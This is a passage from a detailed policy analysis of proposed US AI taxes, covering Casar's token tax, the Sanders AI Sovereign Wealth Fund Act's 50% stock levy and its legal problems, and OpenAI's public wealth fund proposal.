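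Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter. A 3% tax on a year of sales at that pace would raise about $3.2 billion, enough to pay for about 40,000 jobs if each cost $80,000 a year, including benefits and administration. Taxing Google and other developers would raise more, but if unemployment rose to 10%, about ten million more people would be out of work.

Casar expects the revenue to grow with the problem, since companies that replace more workers will buy more AI. But employers replace people with AI because it is cheaper. If they replaced ten million workers who cost $80,000 each, or $800 billion a year in total, and paid $200 billion for the AI that took over the work, a 3% tax on those sales would raise $6 billion, enough to pay for 75,000 jobs. Even a 30% tax would pay for only 750,000, if sales held up. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht,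 2026) quotes Anton Korinek, an economist who takes the threat of mass displacement seriously, as saying that a tax on compute would raise only "a little bit of money".

The tax could fund a useful programme in a mild downturn, but Congress would have to find most of the money elsewhere if the worst forecasts came true. Casar wants to spend it on jobs because he finds a small payment to everyone "dystopic" and compares relying on retraining to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic. Weinberg instead proposes, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, that the government hold the money in a protected fund for displaced workers until it is clearer which of them need help and what kind. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which buys AI and, he says, would be willing to pay a 10% tax on using it. His approach suits the current evidence better, because nobody yet knows which industries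 AI will hit hardest. But a large fund with no fixed purpose would tempt Congress to spend it on something else.

### Why many economists dislike taxing tokens

Businesses buy AI tokens to help produce other things. An accounting firm uses them to prepare tax returns, and a drug company uses them to search for new medicines. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax final goods freely should not tax the inputs that firms buy from one another. A tax on inputs makes firms produce things less efficiently, so there is less to share out. The tax can also build up along a supply chain, since each firm may pay it again in the price of what it buys.

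Albrecht, an economist, applies this argument to AI and compares taxing compute to raising the price of ladders to help people who climb trees with their bare hands. Most of his criticism concerns taxes on chips and data centres. Korinek and Lee Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing what AI produces, provided the tax exempts sales to businesses. In *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), they distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. They also expect governments will have to rely less on taxing wages if demand for human labour falls.

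A business exemption would make the tax more efficient, but it would defeat Casar's purpose by removing most of Anthropic's sales from the tax, including sales to employers who were replacing staff. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, has proposed the reverse, a token tax on commercial uses only, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Whether to exempt businesses depends on whether slowing automation is desirable. Casar says it is, because workers need time to adjust. Someone who thinks cheap AI will make most workers better off will see the slowdown as a waste.

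The waste would be small at the starting rates. Economists estimate it as roughly half of D, times the square of the tax rate, times sales. If D is 1.5, a 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would waste about $11 million and raise about $510 million. A 30% tax would waste about a hundred times as much, more than $1 billion, but raise at most ten times as much revenue. Efficiency is therefore a weak argument against the 3% tax companies would pay now, but a strong one against the higher rates that might follow a jump in unemployment.

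Albrecht also argues that a tax on AI capital lowers wages, because investors put their money elsewhere and workers have fewer tools, and Cato Institute (2026) agrees. The argument is convincing for workers whom AI makes more productive, but it fails for people whose jobs AI can do completely, because their employer will pay them no more than the machine costs. A tax that makes the machine more expensive can raise their wages, though consumers pay for it.

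### The case that the tax system favours machines

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the rest of the tax system was well designed, but Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American system is not. They estimated that the tax on labour was over 25%, while the effective tax on software and equipment had fallen to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Employers therefore have a reason to automate work even where a machine is no better than a person. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, so replacing workers would also reduce government revenue.

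The tax code favors AI over employees in two ways. A company can deduct either a clerk's $60,000 salary or the cost of an AI service from its taxable profits, but it owes payroll tax of 7.65%, or $4,590, only on the salary. The cloud company that supplies the AI can also deduct the full cost of its chips at once, which helps keep the service cheap. According to OnLabor, Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater argue that a tax on tokens and robots would remove some of this incentive to replace people.

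Casar's starting rate would change few decisions. If the AI service costs $20,000, a 3% tax raises the price to $20,600, and the company still saves about $44,000 by replacing the clerk. If the service costs $63,000, the tax raises the price to $64,890, slightly more than the $64,590 the clerk costs, so the clerk keeps the job. Acemoglu and his colleagues thought automation did the most harm for the least benefit in close cases like this, because a worker loses a job and the company saves almost nothing.

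But one can accept this diagnosis without supporting a tax on AI. Albrecht reports that Restrepo himself opposes a compute tax and asked the Wall Street Journal why anyone would want to raise the cost of everything that uses compute. The simpler remedy is to tax workers less or capital more. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* found support for that approach among several think tanks in August 2026. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings wanted a broad reform of capital taxes, while the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wanted to change the rules on writing off equipment and to tax fortunes made from AI before they pass to heirs. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, preferred to tax the profits that AI produces.

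AI companies pay a profits tax only when they make profits, though other taxes reach some of their gains earlier. Investors owe capital gains tax when they sell shares, and data centres pay property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia was able to lower its residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of its data centres (Fortune, 2026). But many local governments give up part of that property tax to attract projects, and shareholders who never sell may never pay tax on their gains. The broad reforms would raise more money and distort business less than a token tax, but they would be much harder to pass because they would raise taxes on many industries that can lobby against them.

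### Other taxes and longer unemployment benefits

Other Democrats would tax different things. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September for an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion of federal money and repay it later, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Elizabeth Warren set out her ideas in an article for Time. Ron Wyden published draft texts in October, and Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill in August that she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year.

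| Sponsor | What the plan would tax | Main uses of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | The value of AI tokens or AI revenue | Grants to create jobs |
| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits" | Routes into new jobs, small businesses, higher unemployment benefits |
| Warren | Energy that data centres use, alongside wealth and corporate minimum taxes | Health care, education and a job guarantee |
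| Wyden | The receipts of data centre operators, who would also lose tax breaks | Help for displaced workers |
| Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, clean-up of hazardous waste, infrastructure |

Taxes on data centres are easier to collect than taxes on tokens because an official can read an electricity meter. They are less closely connected to job losses, since data centres also support film streaming, banking and email.

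Wyden's plan for unemployment benefits does the most for people who lose their jobs suddenly. They could collect benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, up from 26 weeks at most in the usual state programme (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). Unemployment would reach that rate if roughly 7.5 million more people were out of work than in October 2026. Casar's tax rates would begin to rise much earlier, at 5% unemployment. Wyden's bill would also help outside a crisis, by setting minimum standards for every state and creating a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary insurance leaves out, such as gig workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). It would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them. Officials would then have to decide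 whether AI had caused a particular person's job loss, which even that person may not know.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes new taxes on technology, also wants better unemployment insurance and more training. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), ITIF argues that higher productivity will lower prices and create more jobs than it destroys. The two sides come closest on better benefits, though they would pay for them differently.

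Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes, published by a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, includes many other options. Ten of the taxes fall on data centres and cloud services, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and the rest on chips, data, or wealth and business in general. One of the employer taxes is a layoff tax. It would directly charge companies that dismiss people, but it would miss companies that stop hiring, which is what the payroll records mostly show. It might also make employers more reluctant to hire.

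Casar's bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and he would then have to introduce it again. Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* reported that in September Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC was hearing no interest in AI taxes from Republicans. Josh Hawley is a partial exception, since he called the push to tax the companies "not bad". Dario Amodei wrote in January that the inequality he expects from AI would justify a stronger tax policy. He warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

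### Counting tokens, moving abroad and avoiding the tax

Developers already count tokens to bill customers, as Casar points out. But the size of a token varies between models. One model may split a sentence into ten tokens and another into fourteen, so a flat tax per token would reward companies for using larger tokens. Taxing the market value of tokens avoids that problem, but some tokens are never sold. When Google uses Gemini to write a summary above its search results, nobody pays for the tokens. The Treasury would have to estimate their price, and Google would argue for a low one. The Treasury would also have to decide how much of the price of an office software subscription is for the AI assistant included in it.

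Sales through cloud marketplaces would also need a rule. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude, and Anthropic counts those sales as its own revenue. Unless the cloud company or Anthropic could deduct the tax the other had paid, the government might tax the same sale twice.

Albrecht warns that a tax on compute would push the training of models to Canada or the Gulf states, which is a serious objection to taxing chips or data centres. A tax on sales can instead depend on where the customer is, so a firm in Chicago pays the same whether its tokens come from Virginia or Norway, much as European countries charge value-added tax on foreign software. The government would then have to collect from foreign sellers and would probably have to exempt American companies' exports so they could compete abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, objects that any such tax would slow American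 developers and help China. At 3% the effect would probably be slight, but a rate that rose steeply in a recession would hit the companies just as customers were cutting their spending.

Open-weight models offer an easier way to avoid the tax. A company running one on its own servers produces no invoice that a tax inspector could check, and it would owe the tax only if it was reducing workforce costs. It could say it was improving its service and had chosen not to replace people who left. For most companies, chips and engineers would cost more than a 3% tax saving. At a tax rate of 20%, many large firms would find it worthwhile to run their own models, and the best ones available to them would be Chinese. The bill would need to base the tax on what a company does, such as how many tokens it processes, rather than on its reasons.

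The tax would cost small users little. Even if developers passed on all of it, a design studio that spends $200 a month on AI would pay about $6 more.

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a sceptic's objection that a new AI tax would be regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people. A tax on something everyone needs would do that, but poorer households spend little on AI directly, so an AI tax would reach them mostly through small increases in other prices.

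### Market power under a token tax

The tax would redistribute some of the proceeds of market power without reducing that power. A company that paid it could still raise its prices, refuse a customer or keep its best model for its own products. Because every large developer would pay the same rate, the tax also would not help customers find another supplier.

The tax could strengthen the largest companies in some ways. A 3% tax on revenue takes a fifth of the profit of a company with a 15% margin, and all the profit of a newcomer with a 3% margin. Google could cover the cost from its advertising business. The bill applies only to large models, which should protect the smallest developers, but not a company that has just grown big enough to compete with the leaders.

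A tax on sales also favours companies that use their own AI models in their own products. If Anthropic sells tokens to a search company, that sale is taxable, but Google makes no sale when it uses Gemini in its own search engine. The token calculation and the rule on affiliated companies would close this gap if the Treasury valued internal use properly. If it set the value too low, Google would gain an advantage over Anthropic, and cloud companies would have one more reason to buy the developers they supply.

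The tax would also do little about the industry's political influence. The biggest gifts to Leading the Future, the committee that backs light regulation, came from the personal fortunes of investors and executives, and a tax on company revenue does not apply to those. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the government should collect the tax in shares instead of cash, because shares can come with votes and board seats.

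## The Sanders bill to take half the stock of AI companies

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would require every AI company above a certain size to pay a tax in shares, transferring half of its stock to the public. A sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares, vote with them and pay out part of their value each year.

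The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax paid in stock. They wanted a rate high enough to give the public a voice and compensate workers and creators, while driving away as little private investment as possible. They did not envision a controlling interest, but Sanders chose 50%.

### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* taxes any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business. Four kinds of business count:

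- AI data centres. These include any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or very power-hungry racks, whatever its computers do.
- Chips, computers, networking and storage equipment for AI data centres or for running AI at scale.
- Developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. The Treasury would adjust this number every year as training methods improve.
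- Researching or making advanced robots, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work partly on their own.

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the bill targets the largest AI companies, but its $200 million threshold would also cover much smaller ones. Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* lists Dell, IBM, Tesla and Nvidia among the companies the bill would cover. A large bitcoin mine with liquid cooling could also qualify.

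The bill takes half of a company's stock as soon as its sales pass the threshold, which could also discourage growth. Suppose a robot maker sells $190 million a year and is worth ten times its sales, or $1.9 billion. If its sales pass $200 million, its owners lose half the company, and their remaining stake would not be worth $1.9 billion until sales reached $380 million. They might prefer to stop growing. They could not avoid the threshold by splitting the company in two, because the bill adds together the receipts of businesses under common control. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that firms would organise themselves around the threshold instead of around what customers want. A tax that took 1% at $200 million and rose gradually would avoid most of this problem.

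### Payment in new shares

After a company has paid, the Treasury must hold 50% of all its shares. The company must create new shares to reach that level, whatever its own rules say about issuing stock. Suppose it has 1,000 shares and is worth $1 million, or $1,000 a share. It issues 1,000 more to the Treasury and gets nothing in return. Its products and bank balance haven't changed, so it is still worth $1 million, but each of the 2,000 shares is now worth $500. An investor with 100 shares still has 100, but they are now 5% of the company instead of 10%.

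The Treasury would get half of each class of stock, so the Anthropic founders' voting power on most matters would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

Half the votes would usually be enough to control a company. American companies commonly give a board seat to whichever candidate gets the most votes, and many small shareholders never vote. A shareholder with exactly half the votes could fill every seat unless nearly all the others voted against it. The bill requires the fund's managers to take as many seats as its shares allow.

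A tax paid in shares is harder to avoid than a cash tax on profits. A company can report healthy earnings to investors and almost none to the tax authorities, but it cannot make the public's shares worthless without making its other shares worthless too. Collecting shares would also give the public a stake in a company like Anthropic years before the company pays much profits tax.

The tax continues for as long as the company issues stock, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For every new share the company sells to an investor or gives an employee, it must give the Treasury another. Suppose the company in the example, now with 2,000 shares worth $500 each, needs $100,000 from new investors. Without this rule it would sell them 200 shares. Under the rule, investors will pay only $450 a share because the Treasury's free shares will dilute theirs, so the company has to sell 222 shares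 and give the Treasury another 222. The original owners' 1,000 shares fall in value from $500,000 to $450,000, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar the company raises.

If the rule had applied to Anthropic when it raised $81 billion in November, its private owners would have lost roughly $40 billion. A company facing that cost would borrow instead of selling shares, and heavy debt makes failure more likely. Exempting shares that a company sells for cash would remove this problem, but the public's portion would then shrink with each sale.

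A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's portion to 60%. Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI goods or services a year would have to report their suppliers, which would help the Treasury find companies that had not come forward.

### Seven commissioners and their directors

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Three more would need experience in managing large funds, in AI, and in privacy. The other two would be the chair and vice-chair.

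The president would have to choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the names as bipartisan, but the bill gives four of the lists to the Senate majority leader and three to the Speaker of the House. Minority leaders get none, and senior minority members of certain committees are only consulted. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, though a leader could fill the other seats with sympathetic independents. With Democrats winning both chambers in November 2026, one party would write all seven lists in 2027. Giving three lists to the minority leaders would make the commission as bipartisan as the press release claims.

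The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners could not own stock in the companies they oversee, have worked for one in the two years before joining the commission, or take a job with one for five years after leaving it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

The fund would have to be managed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list doesn't include profit, and a company can be solvent without earning much. Company directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors could put the five goals first even when that cost the other owners money, and nobody could sue them for it.

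Suppose a developer plans to sell an AI agent that does the work of call-centre staff. The fund's directors could vote against it to protect those workers. If they blocked it, a teachers' pension fund that owned some of the remaining shares would lose money with no legal remedy, and there would be less profit to finance the bill's payments to the public. The bill doesn't rank its goals, so the commissioners would have to decide how much income to give up to protect jobs.

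### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, or $350 billion. That is a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But Congress would first have to vote to spend the money, and it could choose to spend it on health care, education or housing instead of sending people cheques.

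The estimate implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion, so it must include chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI developers. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion in June. Five per cent of that would be about $365 a person. Neither figure accounts for the fall in share prices that would probably follow once investors learned that the government was about to control the boards.

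Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. At its November valuation, Anthropic would have to pay out $87.5 billion a year in total, which is more than its annualized revenue of about $68 billion.

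The alternative is to sell shares. In the tax law blog article *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) objects that the government's portion would shrink with each sale until it had nothing left to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its half of each company would fall to about 30% in ten years. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that so large a stake leaves room for regular sales without weakening the public's influence. Sanders's bill is unclear, since it provides that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares but doesn't plainly forbid one. The fund might also borrow against its shares, but then it would owe interest whether or not the companies did well.

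### Who bears the losses

Sanders's office claims that if the companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. This is only partly true. The government could not lose an investment, because it would have paid nothing for its shares, but as owner of half of each company it would bear half of any fall in value. If the fund's value halved, the payment would drop to about $500. Alaska's payments from its oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

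The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but R Street doubts that lenders would believe the ban would hold. Washington repeatedly rescued its government-sponsored enterprises, such as the mortgage companies, even though their debt carried a notice that the government did not guarantee it. If lenders expect a rescue, they check a company less carefully, and its managers can take bigger risks. Congress could still find rescue money outside the fund, and voters who relied on an annual cheque would press it to do so.

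R Street also expects presidents to push companies for higher dividends before elections. That danger is real, but R Street wrongly describes the tax as a levy on gross receipts that would leave companies without cash to reinvest. Receipts only determine which companies owe the tax. Those companies pay it in shares, so the initial payment takes no cash.

### Ninety days to break up

The bill would require AI companies to separate from every other kind of business within 90 days, so that the public got half of Google's AI operations without getting half of its advertising. An AI company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to it, share a director with it or form a joint venture with it, and a non-AI business could not own an AI company. Amazon and Google would therefore have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Read literally, the rule would also stop an insurance company from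 owning AI shares, which Sanders presumably did not intend.

Ninety days is nowhere near enough time to separate a company's AI business. AT&T had almost two years to carry out its 1984 break-up, and its local telephone companies were already separate subsidiaries. R Street points out that AI is now part of nearly every service the big technology companies offer. Google would have to decide which engineers, data centres and patents belonged to search and which to Gemini, then work out what each business should pay the other. The new AI company would lose the advertising income that funds Google's AI research just as it became liable for the tax. If Google missed the deadline, the company liable for the tax would not yet exist.

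### Slowing AI down without coordinating rivals

Sanders wants to use the commission's votes to give Americans "the ability to slow it down". But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct.

Suppose the commission fears that the next generation of models will be able to design dangerous viruses. If it delays only OpenAI's model, Anthropic and Google will release theirs and take OpenAI's customers. If it delays all three, it coordinates when rivals release their products, which is one of the most basic competitive decisions a company makes. The commission could tell its directors to apply the same safety test at each company and leave each board to vote separately. Even then, the test would hold back all three, and a private shareholder could sue.

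The ban makes sense because an owner of half of every company in an industry gains if they all raise their prices, and customers would need protection from that. Congress could keep the ban and add an exception for published safety standards. But a regulator can impose one safety rule on a whole industry without owning any of it, and the rule also binds developers the tax doesn't cover. Slowing AI down is therefore a poor reason to take the shares.

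### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company is a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be, even if the government calls it a tax. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York took property when it made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for cable television equipment. He adds that if Congress could avoid the amendment by calling a seizure a tax, it could take a house by imposing a tax payable in land-use rights.

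Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax does not have to be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells, which the state returned to the Chesapeake Bay so that young oysters could grow on them. Existing shareholders would also keep their shares, which the new shares would only dilute.

They admit that the hardest test is whether shares are fungible, meaning that one is as good as another, like dollars or oyster shells. Listed shares have a market price and companies often use them in place of cash, but no court has decided whether they are fungible. OpenAI's shares would be harder to treat as fungible because the company is still private. The strongest point against the bill is that Sanders wants the shares largely because their votes would give control over the companies, whereas Maryland could not use its shells to run the oyster business.

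Courts might strike down the bill even if they accepted that it was a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct tax" among the states by population. If courts treated the levy as a tax on property, a state with 2% of Americans would have to bear 2% of it, even if it had no AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect this challenge and think the scope of the requirement is uncertain.

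As written, the bill would probably lose in court. A court that ruled it a taking would not necessarily strike it down, but the government would owe the owners the value of their shares. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year. He could make the bill easier to defend by letting companies pay in cash instead of stock, or by taking a smaller stake without votes, but either change would give up some of the control he wants.

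### Whether a president could fire the commissioners

The bill allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court held, 6–3, that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. An agency exercises that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

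A court would probably find that Sanders's commissioners exercised executive power, because they would hold shares that a statute had forced companies to issue and would use them to pursue goals set by Congress. Sanders could argue that the commissioners would be investors, since they would vote shares and would not issue regulations or judge cases. That argument might work for a fund that only collected dividends.

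Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that the commission is modelled on the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors on the day it decided *Slaughter*, but it did so because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new commission lacks.

If the commissioners had no protection against removal, a president could dismiss the four most likely to object and leave their seats empty. The bill sets no quorum, so the other three could still vote half the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump could have used this fund to replace Anthropic's board during the dispute over military use of Claude.

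The Research Service suggests that Congress can still slow such agencies down by requiring a quorum or a large majority for decisions. Requiring five of the seven members to agree would help, but it could also deadlock the commission. Shareholder meetings usually need a majority of the shares to be present, so a deadlocked commission that stayed away could prevent a company from holding a valid meeting.

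### The claim from collective knowledge

Sanders defends public ownership by arguing that companies built AI on humanity's books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, which they took without permission or payment. His summary quotes Sam Altman's remark that developers trained their models on the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". Bearer-Friend and Polcz extend the claim to people who hold no copyright, because developers also used ordinary people's words and faces. They cite Clearview, which built a face-recognition system from online photographs and settled a lawsuit by giving the people affected a 23% stake.

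Somin answers that almost everything people make relies on earlier knowledge. A refrigerator depends on physics that its manufacturer did not discover, but nobody thinks this entitles the public to half of the manufacturer. If developers broke copyright law, authors can sue. Under Sanders's bill, a novelist whose books trained Claude would get the same payment as everyone else. ICLE adds that raw data has little value until someone works out how to use it.

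The refrigerator comparison is imperfect because a refrigerator maker uses an idea that anyone may use, while AI developers copied specific works in full and sell a product that can compete with the people who wrote them. A model could not exist without the text. But rival developers could draw on much the same public text, and some built far better models than others, so their own work must account for part of the value. The argument supports a public claim on some of the gains, but doesn't show that the public's share should be 50%.

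The argument that AI wealth belongs to humanity because models were trained on people's writing fits the bill's terms poorly. The government would take half of Nvidia, although Nvidia's chips were not trained on anyone's writing. And if the wealth belongs to humanity, a Brazilian journalist has as good a claim to it as an American one, but the fund would pay only Americans.

Sanders's comparison with Alaska has a related weakness. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute observes that Alaska and Norway built their funds from natural resources that the government already owned or controlled. Nobody owned humanity's writings as a whole before AI companies used them. Supporters can still argue that Congress may tax a windfall regardless of who owned the raw material, but that simpler argument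 would justify an ordinary tax just as well.

### Too dangerous for private hands

The other argument for public ownership is that AI is dangerous. Charles Jennings, a former AI company executive, called for nationalisation in 2023 and compared AI to atomic energy. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. His broader complaint, that companies competing for customers are badly placed to decide how much danger everyone else should accept, is stronger.

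Congress put atomic energy under public control in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. Congress let private companies run reactors from 1954. The commission could restrict access to uranium, but nobody can do that with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An American takeover would cover the strongest models, while the downloaded ones would stay in circulation.

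If AI is comparable to a nuclear weapon, Sanders's plan to take half the stock makes little sense, because the danger argues for full public control or strict licensing. A half stake suits someone who mainly wants to share the money. Avi-Yonah, who takes the danger seriously, would prefer the government to hold a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions. He would also consider regulating AI companies like the public utilities of the New Deal. Either would let the public block company decisions without the government taking half the profits. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (the first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator), share the senator's worry about billionaires but, like Avi-Yonah, think there are better ways to address it.

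The best reply from supporters of ownership is that an owner learns things sooner than a regulator. A regulator usually sees a product when the company submits it, or after something has gone wrong. A director can ask about a project while it is still a budget request and vote against it. This is an advantage, although Congress could get part of it by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities during training.

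Supporters also compare AI to electricity. Fortune (2026) reported that only about 10% of rural Americans had power in the 1930s, largely because private utilities found them unprofitable to serve, and that the companies sued when the federal Tennessee Valley Authority intervened. AI developers have been much more eager to sell to everyone, so the comparison fits best where they withhold their strongest models. Even there, the precedent supports building a public alternative more than taking half the stock of existing firms, because the Authority built its own dams and power lines and bought the main private utility in Tennessee in 1939.

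### State control of information

David Sacks warned that conservatives who fear a government digital currency should fear a government AI even more. According to Ma, he predicted that such a system would "curate reality" and have the power to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that a government that shares in the profits will end up directing the industry.

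Writing for Cato, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) ask in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* whether officials could limit a chatbot's criticism of the government, or use their position as owner to read what citizens had asked it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Officials would normally need legal authority to demand that information, but the fund's directors could sit on the board that sets the privacy policy.

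Supporters of the bill can point out that private owners already have these powers. Elon Musk, for example, controls both an AI developer and a social network. The commission would at least have to publish its votes. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their benefits for democracy. The government can also interfere without owning shares, as it did when it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market.

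A customer who distrusts Musk's chatbot can use Anthropic's, but switching would offer much less protection if one commission held half the votes at every large American developer. After *Slaughter*, that commission would probably answer to the president. Somin advises progressives not to create a power they would be unwilling to see their opponents use, and the bill does not adequately address that concern. Congress could forbid the fund's directors from influencing models' answers about politics or seeing users' conversations. Those bans would reduce the danger, but a president who could fire the commissioners would also have a lot of influence over whether anyone enforced them.

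### Lost investment and moving abroad

Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax, which would take a smaller stake than the 50% in the Sanders bill, would reduce investment in AI and might delay its development. They expect the industry's profits to be attractive enough to limit the damage, and they consider the delay a smaller problem than the harms of AI.

Sanders's bill would tax every future share issue and every company that later grows past the threshold, so investors in the next Anthropic would know from the start that half of it would go to the Treasury. They would put in less money or demand a much larger return. A tax that nobody expected and nobody thought Congress would repeat might do little harm, because it would fall on investment already made. R Street also notes that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March proposed a moratorium on data centres, which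 would hold back the growth that his $7 trillion fund depends on.

Cato's warning about picking winners is a weaker objection to the bill. Huddleston and DeHaven recall that commentators once thought MySpace and Yahoo had won their markets for good, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in them. But the bill would take half the stock of every company above the threshold, so the government would not have to guess which will succeed. The warning applies better to deals the government makes with individual companies.

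R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends broad taxes and general rules instead of taking company stock. Neither would put government officials on company boards. A profits tax would collect nothing from unprofitable companies, but Congress could tax their shareholders' gains.

Companies might also leave the country. In a review of Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article for *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Harpaz (2025) asked whether the United States would be at a disadvantage if it alone taxed AI this way. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built an impressive model in an economy where the state plays a large part in private business. The example shows that a state with influence over companies can still have good AI developers, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government took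 half of a company that investors had funded on other terms.

The bill makes it hard for an existing company to avoid the tax by moving abroad. If Anthropic moved its legal home to Ireland but kept the same shareholders, the tax would generally still apply, unless Anthropic already did substantial business there. It would also generally apply to a company that moved its registration abroad but kept its managers and much of its business in America. But these rules don't cover a company that has always been foreign. Engineers who left Anthropic could start a rival in London with British investors and most of their staff there, sell to American customers, and keep all their shares.

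## OpenAI's public wealth fund and the talks on a government stake

OpenAI proposed its own form of public ownership two months before Sanders asked for half of the AI companies' stock. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a collection of policy ideas published on 6 April, called for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI. By July OpenAI was in discussions to give the government 5% of its shares.

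### What OpenAI proposed

The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. It would pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, a sympathetic commentary, argues that as machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to the machines' owners, so people who live on wages need to become owners too.

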